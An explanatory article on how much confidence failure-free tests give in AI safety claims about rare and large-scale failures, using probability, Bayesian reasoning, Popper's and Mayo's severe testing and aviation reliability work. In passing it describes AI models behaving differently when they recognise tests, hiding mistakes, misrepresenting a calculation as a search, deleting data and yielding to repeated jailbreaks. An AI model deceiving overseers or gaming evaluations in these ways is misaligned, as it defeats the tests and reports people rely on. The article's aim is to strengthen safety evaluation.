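# Confidence in AI safety claims about rare and large-scale failures

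## Why tests can miss rare and large-scale failures

AI developers test a model before releasing it and use the results to draw conclusions about how it will behave once people use it. Many of these conclusions are safety claims, which state that a system will not fail in a named way, or will do so no more often than a stated rate, under stated conditions. Examples are "this chatbot will not give members of the public instructions for making a nerve agent" and "this coding assistant deletes files without permission in fewer than one task in 100,000". Several such claims, with the evidence for each, can make up a safety case. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

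Some failures are very rare, and others can happen only after a model has worked for hours or when millions of people use it. A claim that such failures won't happen can be false for months or years without anyone encountering a counterexample. Meanwhile, test results and users' experience will seem to support the claim.

Three statements about a failure are easy to confuse. "It never happens" covers every use of the system, past and future, so one failure refutes it and no number of clean tests proves it. "It happens at most once in ten million replies" is weaker and usually more useful. A single failure does not refute it, but a count of failures over enough replies can. "We have not seen it happen" only describes the result of a search. Later failures do not make it false, and its value depends on how many cases the testers checked and which ones.

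Suppose a model fails once in 100 million replies, and its developer has checked a million replies and found no failures. The developer can correctly say that it has not seen a failure, but would be wrong to say that the model never fails. The claim that the model fails at most once in ten million replies is true, but the test doesn't justify it. A million replies without a failure support only a much higher upper bound (the highest failure rate still compatible with the results).

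### Failure rate and exposure

The failure rate is the probability that one use of the system produces the failure in question. A use may be a reply, a conversation or a whole task, as long as the safety claim specifies which. Exposure is the number of uses, hours or steps in which the failure could have occurred. For example, a chatbot with no access to anyone's files cannot delete them, so even a billion of its conversations add nothing to the exposure for file deletion.

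An example from Schwarzer and Niekum shows how a test can miss a rare failure that can happen many times in deployment. Suppose that one prompt in 100 million (a prompt is the input a user sends) leads a chat model to comply with a request it should refuse. The expected number of failures is the failure rate times the number of prompts, which is 0.01 for a test of one million prompts and 100 for a deployment of ten billion.

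The probability of seeing at least one failure takes one more step. If p is the failure rate, a single use goes well with probability 1 − p. If the uses are independent of one another, n of them all go well with probability (1 − p)^n, and so at least one fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a failure rate of one in 100 million this gives:

| Number of uses | Expected failures | Probability of at least one |
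|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100 million | 1 | 63% |
| 1 billion | 10 | 99.995% |
| 10 billion | 100 | practically certain |

Even if nobody makes a mistake, the developer who runs the million-prompt test has a 99% chance of seeing no failures, and the same model is almost certain to fail after release.

Which column matters depends on the harm. For rude replies, a developer would want to know the expected count. When a single failure could be a catastrophe, the probability of at least one matters more. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) frames the problem of testing before release in terms of this probability.

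The assumption that failures are independent may not hold. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) uses it but calls it a practical approximation, since shared conditions on the provider's servers, for instance, may make replies fail together. Such correlation changes the probability of at least one failure, even though the expected number stays the same. If failures come in batches of a hundred, because whoever finds the trigger posts it online and others copy it, ten billion uses still produce 100 failures on average. But that is only one batch on average, and there is a 37% chance of no batch at all. A long period without failures after release would then be weaker evidence of safety than the formula suggests.

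Both calculations also use the same p for testing and deployment. This is valid only if the test and the deployment have the same usage distribution, which is the mix of inputs and situations the system encounters. For example, a failure triggered only by Welsh prompts will be more common in Cardiff than in São Paulo, even though the model is the same. A failure rate is therefore incomplete unless it is reported with a usage distribution.

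### How far use outruns testing

OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users in December 2026, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). According to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, people were sending it over 2.5 billion messages a day, or roughly 29,000 a second, by mid-2025, when it had about 700 million weekly users. The volume is presumably higher now. Even at the 2025 rate, users send as many messages in about 35 seconds as there are prompts in a million-prompt test, and they send ten billion in four days. A failure that occurs once in 100 million messages would happen 25 times a day. These figures exclude use by other companies' software that calls OpenAI's models directly, which OpenAI puts at more than 15 billion tokens (words or pieces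 of words) a minute.

Test sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, according to Jones and colleagues. OpenAI has tested on a much larger scale with a method it calls deployment simulation, in which a new model writes the next reply in real conversations with an older model. Its researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases. Even so, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the method's limit at behaviours that occur about once in 200,000 messages. A behaviour just below that limit could occur some 12,500 times a day at the 2025 volume. OpenAI adds that a million-sample run would probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. The formula gives about a 10% chance that such a failure would appear at least once.

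However, comparing a test with all of ChatGPT's traffic can make testing look worse than it is, because only the uses in which the failure could occur count as exposure. Suppose, for illustration, that one message in ten million is a serious attempt to obtain a recipe for a poison gas. A day's 2.5 billion messages would then contain 250 such attempts, and a test of 1,000 attempts would include as many as occur in four days of real use. This is a good reason to write tests for particular dangers instead of sampling ordinary traffic, provided that the testers' attempts resemble the real ones.

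### Five ways a failure escapes a test

An average failure rate of one in 100 million can describe very different systems. In one, every prompt carries the same minute chance of a bad reply; in another, a single kind of prompt fails every time and all the others are safe. And some failures escape a test for reasons that have little to do with rarity. There are five routes:

- The bad output is a rare sample from an ordinary input. Many people ask for the usual dose of a common painkiller, and one reply in a million puts the decimal point in the wrong place.
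- The input itself is rare. A model refuses to explain how to make a poison in every language the testers tried, and complies in a mixture of two dialects that none of them speaks.
- The failure needs a long task. A coding agent, which is a model that works through a job step by step with software tools, obeys an instruction to leave the customer database alone for 300 steps, then loses track of the instruction and deletes it.
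- The failure needs many users or agents interacting. A million investors each receive the same defensible advice to sell a share, and the price collapses because they all follow it.
- The model behaves differently when somebody tests it. It admits its mistakes when a task looks like an exam and hides them when the task looks like real work.

Of these problems, rare outputs are the easiest to address with more testing. A language model normally chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a prompt on one attempt and comply on another. Jones and colleagues call the probability that a fixed prompt produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability, and they found that it is small but not zero for many prompts. This held even for jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals) that failed on most attempts. They tested Anthropic models from 2024, but the mechanism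 doesn't depend on the models' age. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* points out that a jailbreak might seem useless after failing thousands of times in a test, yet work after a million attempts in the real world.

Ordinary benchmarks can easily miss rare failures. According to Broadwater, they typically sample one to three replies per prompt, often with the model's randomness set to the minimum. If a prompt fails once in 1,000 replies, three replies have a 0.3% chance of including a failure, while 3,000 replies have a 95% chance. Broadwater tested about 90 safety and security prompts and found that models with similar scores on a few replies per prompt could fail at substantially different rates when each prompt was repeated many times.

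Rerunning the same prompts does not reveal failures on rare inputs, because the prompt that triggers the failure is not in the set. The tester needs more prompts, and more varied ones, drawn from the right usage distribution. A test set that leaves out a language will miss failures in that language, however large the set is. A trial release to a small group of users brings the test closer to real use, though Jones and colleagues note that it cannot anticipate how use changes over time. Forecasting methods estimate the risk of the worst inputs from the near misses among the tested ones. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that no forecast from common inputs alone can predict a model's behaviour on rare inputs if its behaviour on common ones carries little information about it.

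Even a million tests of single replies can miss failures that arise only in long tasks. If every step carried the same independent risk, short tests could still be used to estimate the risk of a long task. For example, a failure rate of one in 10,000 per step implies about a 3% chance of failure over 300 steps. But in the deleted database example, the agent fails because of what has built up over the earlier steps, and short tests never reach that state. How often real failures happen this way is partly an empirical question. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), the full paper on OpenAI's method, reports that simulating several turns of a conversation instead of one did not meaningfully improve its estimates. Those experiments were preliminary, and it would be rash to assume that the finding holds for agents that work for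 hours.

The investors' case is even harder to test. A tester could ask the model about the share a million times, grade each answer separately and correctly pass them all, because no single answer is at fault. To observe the failure, the tester would have to simulate a market in which many users or agents act on the answers and respond to each other. Each run of that simulation counts as one trial, even if it contains a million replies.

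Adding test cases also doesn't correct for differences between the test setting and real use. Williams and colleagues ran into this problem with "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser tool as a calculator and presents the action to the user as a search. For OpenAI's model GPT-5.4, they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later measured 35.2 in real use, about 21 times as many. They attribute the error mainly to mismatches between their simulation and the live product. A larger sample from the same simulation would have made their estimate more precise without correcting for those mismatches.

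If a model can recognise tests, its behaviour in them can differ systematically from its behaviour in real use. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 labelled material from traditional test sets as a test almost every time, but did so for only about 5% of real conversations. A model that recognises a test does not necessarily behave better in it. But if it does, running another million recognisable prompts will only produce more examples of its good behaviour.

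## When the absence of a refutation is evidence

The absence of a counterexample supports a claim only to the extent that one would probably have appeared if the claim were false. A test run without failures is therefore weak evidence of safety if an unsafe model would probably have produced the same result, for example because it recognised the tests.

Bayes' theorem, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, turns this into a calculation. Let H be the safety claim and E the observation that a test found no failure. Write P(E | H) for the probability of E if H is true. After seeing E, the probability that H is true is P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E), and the probability that H is false is P(E | not H) × P(not H) / P(E). Dividing one by the other cancels P(E):

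P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

The odds that the claim is true after the test equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. If a clean result is ten times as probable when the claim is true as when it is false, it multiplies the odds by ten.

Suppose the claim is that a system never fails. Then P(E | H) is 1, as long as the grader (the person or model that decides whether an output counts as a failure) raises no false alarms. Let q be the probability that a flawed system would also have come through the test without a failure. The likelihood ratio is 1/q, and a prior belief of π becomes

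π / (π + (1 − π) × q)

If q is 1, the belief stays at π, however many tests the system passes. As q approaches 0, the belief approaches certainty.

### What would a flawed system look like?

Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a system never fails, and the system then passes 1,000 independent tests. To find q, they need to estimate how often the system would fail if it were flawed.

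They might assume that a flawed system is equally likely to have any failure rate from 0 to 1. A system with failure rate p passes all the tests with probability (1 − p)^1000, which averages 1/1,001 over all values of p. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1,001. This raises the odds from 1:9 to about 111:1, which is a belief of 99.1%.

If they instead assume that a flawed system would fail once in a million uses, it would pass all 1,000 tests 99.9% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.001, and the belief rises to 10.01%. Reaching 99% would take about 6.8 million tests without a failure.

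| Assumption about a flawed system | Chance that it passes 1,000 tests | Belief that the system never fails |
|---|---|---|
| Any failure rate from 0 to 1, with equal probability | 0.1% | 99.1% |
| Fails once in 1,000 uses | 37% | 23% |
| Any power of ten from one in a billion to 1, with equal probability | 64% | 15% |
| Fails once in a million uses | 99.9% | 10.01% |

The prior belief and the test results are the same in every row, so the whole difference comes from the assumption about how often flawed systems fail. Giving every rate from 0 to 1 the same probability implies that nine flawed systems in ten would fail more than once in ten uses. On that assumption, ten good replies from a chatbot should raise the belief that it never fails from 10% to 55%. Hardly anyone would accept that conclusion about a real chatbot, since developers usually notice such frequent failures long before release.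 Spreading the probability evenly over powers of ten is a more sensible way to express ignorance, but the lower limit of one in a billion is arbitrary, and lowering it would make the clean tests even weaker evidence.

### Corroboration and severity

Philosophers of science have reached a similar conclusion without using prior beliefs. Popper (1959), in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, calls a theory corroborated as long as it stands up to tests. He adds that not having been falsified yet is not enough, because it is easy to construct any number of theories that fit the known facts. He also thinks the severity of the tests matters more than their number. People have observed black crows far more often than they have measured the electron's charge, yet Popper considers Robert Millikan's value for that charge better corroborated than "all crows are black".

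Popper also holds that once a theory is well corroborated, further cases add very little support unless they differ greatly from the earlier ones. By this standard, the millionth ordinary conversation adds almost no support to the claim that a chatbot never gives out recipes for poison, while a first set of tests in an unfamiliar language may add a lot.

In a note on his definition of a severe test, Popper asks for sincere attempts to refute the theory. In *Severe Testing* (2025), the philosopher Deborah Mayo explains why she thinks sincerity can't be enough. A team of testers can work honestly for a month and still search in the wrong places. Her own definition, in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), concerns what the test could have detected. Data support a hypothesis if they agree with it and if the hypothesis, were it false, would very probably not have passed the test so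 well. When a method had little or no chance of finding flaws, Mayo calls the result "bad evidence, no test".

She illustrates the idea with her own weight. Before a trip to Britain she weighs herself on three scales, and when she returns, all three show a gain of four to five pounds. She has also checked that each scale registers three extra pounds when she holds three one-pound books. It would be an absurd coincidence if the scales measured the books correctly but were all wrong about her weight. AI testers can make a similar check by planting known failures among a model's replies and seeing whether the grader catches them.

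### Testability

Software engineers use "testability" to mean the chance that a test exposes a fault that is present. *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1996) defines it as the probability that the grader rejects a test, given that the program is faulty and that the input comes from a specified distribution. This equals the probability that a faulty program fails on the test input multiplied by the probability that the grader detects the failure. If testability is t, a faulty program passes T independent tests with probability (1 − t)^T, which is q in the formula above. Bertolino and Strigini point out that with a prior belief of 10% and a testability of one in 10,000 or less, 1,000 clean tests leave the belief at around 10%.

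Under this definition, testability depends partly on the grader. A system that fails on average once in 1,000 uses has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 tests with a perfect grader, and a 61% chance with a grader that misses half the failures. If the grader can't detect the failure, testability is zero and no number of clean tests should change anyone's confidence in the system.

Testability is hard to measure. Engineers can plant faults in a program and count how many their tests expose, but Bertolino and Strigini consider this method untrustworthy for complex software because nobody knows whether the planted faults resemble the real ones. The same doubt applies to failures planted among an AI model's replies, since a grader that catches every crude planted failure may still miss a subtle real one.

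Testability also tends to fall as developers fix the faults they find. Tests first expose the faults that cause the most failures, so the remaining faults are harder to expose with the same kind of test. If a developer trains a model on the prompts it failed and then reruns those prompts, a clean result is much weaker evidence than a clean first run would have been. Bertolino and Strigini describe a sensible debugging process as one that keeps switching to new kinds of input, chosen to expose the faults likely to remain.

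One way to raise a system's testability is to make a faulty program fail more often, but this makes the program more dangerous if testing misses the fault. Bertolino and Strigini recommend improving the grader instead, for example by having it check the program's internal state as well as its output. For an AI agent, a comparable step would be to check the commands it runs as well as the final result.

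### Where Bayesians and severe testers disagree

Both accounts give no credit for passing a test that a flawed system would almost certainly have passed. If the claim can be false in only one way, they also rank tests in the same order, because the likelihood ratio (1/q) and the severity (1 − q) both fall as q, the probability that a flawed system passes, rises. They disagree about which other factors matter.

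A Bayesian needs a prior belief to judge how likely it is that a program that passed its tests has no faults. Bertolino and Strigini show why with an example of 10,000 programs, of which 200 are perfect. Each faulty program has a 5% chance of passing a series of tests, so by a common convention, passing gives "95% confidence" that a program has no faults. All 200 perfect programs pass, but so do about 490 of the 9,800 faulty ones, so a program that passed has only a 29% chance of being perfect.

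Mayo would not regard this as a fault in severity, because she does not use it to measure how probable a claim is. A claim can be probable and badly tested. A post on her blog, *Highly probable vs highly probed* (2013), adds that a claim and its denial can both have very low severity, whereas their probabilities must add up to 1. Both severities are low in the once-in-a-million case, because 1,000 clean tests barely test whether the system never fails and are no evidence that it sometimes does. Someone deciding whether to release a system still needs some view of how probable a failure is, but severity has the advantage that a developer can't increase it by starting out optimistic.

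Researchers also disagree about which alternatives to consider. Many Bayesians test hypotheses with the Bayes factor, the likelihood ratio between two chosen hypotheses. Mayo objects that the two may not cover all the possibilities. One white swan refutes "all swans are black" and so favors "90% of swans are white" over it by an infinite Bayes factor, even though the swan doesn't rule out 30% or 60%. Similarly, 1,000 tests without a failure are about 23,000 times as likely if a system never fails as if it fails once in 100 uses, but they provide almost no evidence about whether it fails once in a million.

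Mayo accepts that this objection applies to Bayes factor tests and not to Bayesian inference in general. A Bayesian can spread belief over every possible failure rate, but then has to choose how to spread it, and the table above shows how much depends on that choice. Severity avoids the choice by making a more modest claim. Since a flawed system's failure rate could be arbitrarily low, "it never fails" can't pass any finite test severely. "It fails less than once in 100 uses" can, because a system that failed at that rate or more often would have a 99.996% chance of showing at least one failure in 1,000 tests. For "less than once in a million" the figure is 0.1%. (Working backwards from such probabilities gives an upper bound on the failure rate, for which the rule of three is a shortcut.)

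Finally, the tester's rule for when to stop doesn't affect the Bayes factor, which depends only on the data, but it does matter in Mayo's account. Suppose a system fails once in 1,000 uses. If the tester plans exactly 1,000 tests, the system has a 37% chance of passing them all. If the tester continues until there have been 1,000 clean tests in a row, the system will eventually pass, after about 1,720 tests on average. A Bayesian who sees the complete record will count any earlier failures, but someone who sees only the last 1,000 tests could be misled. For safety claims, an incomplete record seems more dangerous than disagreement about how to interpret a complete one.

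### The argument from ignorance

"Nobody has shown that this model helps people build weapons, so it doesn't" is an argument from ignorance. It treats a lack of evidence against a claim as evidence for it. Logic textbooks often list this as a fallacy, but people use a sound version of it every day, such as when they look in the fridge, see no milk, and conclude that there isn't any.

Arguing from the absence of a refutation is sound when someone looked for the failure, could have found it and would have reported it. Under a similar principle, which Mayo calls "arguing from error", the fact that a procedure didn't signal an error is evidence that the error is absent if the procedure would very probably have signalled it. The three conditions also enter the likelihood ratio. If the claim is false, the probability that a counterexample becomes known is the probability that someone looks, times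 the probability that they find a failure if they look, times the probability that they report it if they find it. One small factor is therefore enough to make the absence of a known counterexample almost no evidence. If the probabilities are 50%, 10% and 80%, a false claim has only a 4% chance of being publicly refuted and a 96% chance of having no known counterexample, so the absence of one raises a 10% belief in the claim to only 10.4%.

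When a failure would be conspicuous, the absence of reports can be very good evidence that it isn't happening. If ChatGPT answered one message in 1,000 with gibberish, it would produce more than two million such answers every day, and the problem would be widely reported within hours. But when failures are rare and inconspicuous, any of the conditions can fail.

A safety claim often goes unrefuted because nobody has looked for a counterexample. Testers write tests for the dangers they have thought of, and most users are not testing the model. Someone who asks for the usual dose of a painkiller wants an answer and may have no way to check it. A billion conversations therefore give a particular failure many chances to occur, but almost nobody may be looking for it.

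People who do look for a failure may have had no real chance of finding one. They may run too few tests, or use short tasks when the failure needs long ones. Large numbers of tests are also harder to grade. According to Bertolino and Strigini, a person can examine every result in a small series of tests, but thousands or millions of tests require an automated grader, which usually checks only some of the conditions for a correct result. A search for rarer failures needs more tests, so it may rely on a grader that misses more of the failures.

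Repeating a test doesn't help if its design hides the failure. Mayo gives the example of hormone replacement therapy, which doctors believed protected postmenopausal women against heart disease. Observational studies repeatedly found a benefit. However, the women who took the hormones were healthier, better educated and less obese than those who didn't, and the studies were unlikely to reveal this bias. A large randomised trial later found that the treatment increased the risk of heart disease.

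And people who find a failure may not report it. An attacker who discovers a working jailbreak has a good reason to keep it secret. A company may prefer not to tell its customers that an AI agent deleted their data. A tester may dismiss a strange result as a bug in the test and delete it. Mayo describes a case at Duke University, where more than 100 patients signed up for trials of a model that was supposed to predict which chemotherapy would work for them. A student had warned that the model's developers kept only the samples that fitted it best and removed over half of the original ones. When researchers elsewhere applied the method and kept the test data separate, its predictions were no better than chance. (Organisations and individuals can have many other motives for not looking or not reporting.)

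### Claims that no result could refute

Some claims leave no room for a counterexample. A developer who claims that "the model is safe when people use it responsibly" can blame any harm on irresponsible use, and one who claims that "the model resists realistic attacks" can call any successful attack unrealistic. If every possible result fits the claim in this way, the likelihood ratio is 1 and testing provides no evidence for or against it.

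Popper gives fortune tellers no credit for being right, because their predictions are so cautious and imprecise that they would probably come true anyway. He says elsewhere that astrology falls short of scientific standards despite its "stupendous mass of empirical evidence." Mayo adds that the way people test a claim can make it immune to refutation, even if it could be refuted in principle. For example, "The agent never deletes files without permission" is clear enough to refute, but testers will never refute it if they find an excuse for every deletion.

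Aviation provides an example of how to make vague wording precise. A 1985 US Federal Aviation Administration document required that catastrophic equipment failures be "not anticipated to occur" during the entire operational life of all aeroplanes of one type. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, suggest reading this as a probability below, say, 10%. In their example, 400 aircraft each make 300 flights a year for 30 years, or 3.6 million flights in all. A failure rate of one in ten million flights would be too high, because it implies a 30% chance of at least one failure. The rate would have to be about one in 34 million or lower. With a number in place of "not anticipated", engineers can work out how much evidence they need and whether they could ever collect it.

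Bertolino and Strigini also consider meeting the requirement by showing at least a 90% probability that the software contains no fault capable of causing such a failure. The risk then stays below 10% however many flights there are. This claim needs different evidence, such as formal proofs, inspections and a record of how often similar programs turned out to be free of faults. They think it is plausible only for extremely simple programs, or for specific failures that rigorous checks have excluded. A large language model is far from simple, but some of the barriers around it may qualify. For example, it is easier to support the claim that an agent can't delete the customer database because its account lacks permission than the claim that it will never try to.

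Even then, realistic tests are still useful, because a system that is very likely to be perfect could still be very bad if it did have a fault. Bertolino and Strigini give the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, whose guidance system had a defect that was certain to cause the loss of the mission, and that one realistic test could have exposed.

For most AI behaviour, a testable claim needs a stated failure rate, a setting and a stopping rule. "This coding agent is safe for everyday work" might become "On tasks sampled from customers' requests in September, with the permissions customers normally grant, this version of the agent deletes a file outside the project in fewer than one task in 10,000." The developer could announce that it will run exactly 50,000 tasks, compare the files before and after each, and drop the claim if more than one task has such a deletion. If tasks fail independently,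 an agent that fails once in 10,000 tasks has a 4% chance of passing, while one that fails once in 100,000 has a 91% chance. Allowing no deletions would reduce the worse agent's chance to 0.7%, but the better one would pass only 61% of the time.

The rate turns failures into evidence that people can count. The setting stops the developer from explaining a failure away as unusual use, but the result then doesn't cover other tasks or wider permissions. The stopping rule stops the developer from testing until they get a good run. Rubin (2025) disputes part of the case for such advance plans, arguing that preregistration (recording a plan before the test) does not help others judge severity in Popper's sense. Preregistration still matters for severity in Mayo's sense, which depends on how often the whole procedure would let a false claim pass.

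The plan should also cover what happens after a fix. Bertolino and Strigini describe how testing of critical software restarts from scratch whenever engineers change the program, because nobody can be sure that a particular fix made it more reliable. By the same standard, a developer who retrains the agent after a deletion can't add the new version's clean tasks to the old version's.

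## What a failure-free test run shows in numbers

Suppose a developer runs n tests and sees no failures. A system with failure rate p gets through n independent tests with probability (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows. The value of p at which it drops to 5% is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Taking natural logarithms of the equation gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

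| Tests without a failure | Exact upper bound | Rule of three | Failures per day still possible at one billion uses a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.991 in 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | about 3 million |
| 1 million | 2.996 in a million | 3 in a million | about 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 0.9986 in a billion | 1 in a billion | about 1 |

The last column gives upper bounds, not forecasts, since a system that never fails would produce the same three results. The 95% is also not the probability that this system's failure rate lies below the bound, as Bertolino and Strigini's 10,000 programs illustrate.

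The rule also gives the size of test that a claim needs. To support "at most once in 100 million replies", a developer needs 300 million replies without a failure. The system has to be much better than the claim to be likely to pass. One that fails on average once in 100 million replies has only a 5% chance of passing, while one that fails a tenth as often has a 74% chance. Allowing for a single failure raises the requirement to about 474 million replies.

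### The chance that the good run continues

Someone deciding on a release may care less about the failure rate than about the probability that the next m uses all go well. Calculating that requires a prior belief about the failure rate. The traditional choice is the uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n clean tests, Bayes' theorem turns it into the density (n + 1)(1 − p)^n. Averaging the chance of m further successes, (1 − p)^m, over this density gives

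P(no failure in the next m uses) = (n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

For m = 1, this is the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the 18th century. If m equals n, the result is about one half, so a clean run has only an even chance of lasting as long again. If m is 1,000 times n, it is about 0.1%. A developer who tests a million replies and then releases the model to a billion uses a day would, on this prior, have one chance in 1,000 of getting through the first day without a failure. (The same formula can help to set the size of each step in a staged release.)

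In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) derived the equivalent result for software that runs continuously. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of another t hours without one is t₀ / (t₀ + t). They were considering requirements such as the civil aircraft limit of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours. An observer with no other evidence would have to watch the system run without failure for a billion hours, or 114,000 years, before the chance of another billion failure-free hours reached 50%.

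They admit that their "ignorance" prior is rather unrealistic, and the same objection applies to the uniform prior. If the developer instead spreads belief evenly over the powers of ten from one in a billion to 1, the chance of another million clean replies after the first million rises from 50% to 90%, and the chance of a clean first day with a billion uses rises from 0.1% to 11%. But nearly all of that 11% comes from the arbitrary lower limit of one in a billion, and very little from the test.

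Littlewood and Strigini show how little a short test adds for an observer who does have prior beliefs. In their example, the software must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, and it has run for 1,000 hours without a failure. To conclude that it meets the requirement, the observer must start with nearly that much confidence in it. Before the test, one prior that allows this conclusion gives the software a 45.8% chance of lasting a million hours, and the 1,000 failure-free hours raise this to 50%.

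### Aircraft software and driverless cars

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion without using priors. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A single copy would run for an average of ten billion hours, or about 1.1 million years, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running side by side, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years. Fault-tolerant flight computers are so expensive that engineers can rarely afford to test more than ten.

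Butler and Finelli then examine two ways to avoid so much testing. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In data from one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% to under 0.1% over the first six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes. However, each bug is rarer than the one before, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

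The other way is redundancy. Three teams write the same program separately, and the computer takes a majority vote. If each version fails once in a million executions, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But nobody can test whether the failures are independent. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. Independent versions would fail together roughly once in ten billion hours, but these actually do so once in ten million. A hundred years of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and the engineers would believe the system is hundreds of times more reliable than it is.

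Experiments suggest that different versions of a program do not fail independently. Butler and Finelli cite a study in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than they would expect if the versions failed independently. Littlewood and Strigini's explanation is that some inputs are hard for everyone, so if one version fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it too. An AI developer who surrounds a model with filters could also wrongly assume independence. If the model, an input filter and an output filter each miss one dangerous request in 1,000, all three will miss only one in a billion if their failures are independent. They may not be, since a request in an unfamiliar dialect might get past all three.

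The hours and years in these examples don't carry over directly to chatbots. Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and that engineers can test quickly. If a system gets one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough. A chatbot receives inputs far more often, but its developer can run many copies at once. At its 2025 volume, ChatGPT produced three billion replies in about 29 hours of ordinary service. Writing three billion realistic prompts and grading the answers correctly would be much harder. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back at their argument after twenty years and thought its basic message still held. Cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but they thought the main doubt had moved to whether the test equipment and the grader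 were completely trustworthy. They also rejected the common reading that they had set a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can demonstrate. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence that people can collect about it.

In 2013, road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than that. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. If the cars are about as deadly as human drivers, estimating their death rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

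Derek Jones, who writes about evidence-based software engineering, called the 400-year figure silly in an exchange in Strigini (2025), *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, and asked why the fleet should have only 100 cars. With 100,000 cars driving an hour a day on 250 days a year, 8.8 billion miles would take 14 years. (By the same arithmetic, 275 million miles would take just over five months.) Strigini replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking how to justify letting the cars onto the roads in large numbers, and that running Jones's fleet would already require that justification. A large fleet can show how safe the cars are, but only by exposing the public to them before anyone knows how dangerous they are. Testing a chatbot through a billion customer uses exposes customers to the same unknown risk.

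Claims about more frequent harms take much less driving to test. Kalra and Paddock find that a few million miles are enough for injuries and crashes. But a low crash rate doesn't establish a low death rate, because the few crashes that remain could be unusually severe.

### A cautious way to use expert judgement

If testing alone can't support a claim, a developer may want to combine test results with expert judgement, but experts can seldom describe a complete prior. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues ask the expert for only one claim and a level of confidence in it, such as "I am 99% sure that this system fails less than once in 2,000 demands". (A demand is an occasion on which a safety system has to act.) Conservative Bayesian inference then considers every prior that fits this statement and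 uses the one with the worst result, as *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains.

Before any testing, the worst case is easy to find. Write y for the claimed failure rate and x for the expert's doubt. The most pessimistic prior puts all of the expert's confidence at exactly y and all of the doubt at certain failure. The probability that the next demand fails is then

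y × (1 − x) + x = x + y − xy

In the example, this is 1.05%, or about one in 95, and almost all of it comes from the 1% doubt. For the same reason, an expert who wants to treat one in 1,000 as a safe figure must be 99.91% sure that the rate is below one in 10,000, which few experts could justify.

Testing helps quickly at first. After 50 demands without a failure, the remaining doubt can no longer be that the system always fails, because such a system would have failed on the first demand. The worst case is now a failure rate of about one in 50, which would still do damage but gives the system a 36% chance of passing the test. The probability of failure on the next demand falls to 0.0573%, or about one in 1,750. Without the expert's judgment, the exact binomial formula gives a bound of only 5.8% after 50 clean demands, and most of the difference comes from the expert's 99% confidence.

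Further testing brings the figure closer to one in 2,000 but never below it, since the expert has said nothing about lower rates. It can fall below that if the expert also gives some probability to the system having no faults. Bishop and colleagues think experts would find the absence of faults easier to argue for than an extremely low failure rate, at least when the design is simple and there are formal proofs. Neither belief is easy to defend for a large language model.

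The worst-case prior also depends on the quantity being estimated. A figure that is cautious for the next demand isn't necessarily cautious for the next million, so assessors shouldn't simply raise it to the millionth power. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) derive worst-case probabilities for a whole period of operation without failure.

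Bishop and colleagues give an example that relies on testing alone. If a system handles 4,602 demands without a failure, we can be 99% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands. The uniform prior gives this number and the classical bound requires one more test, so the choice between the two methods hardly matters for modest claims like this. Both methods assume that the grader makes no mistakes and that test cases occur with the same probabilities as in real use.

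### Where a strong prior could come from

A prior can be based on evidence, such as how a system works, how its makers built it and how similar systems have performed. Littlewood and Strigini reviewed the main kinds of evidence and found that each could raise confidence, but by less than people tend to assume.

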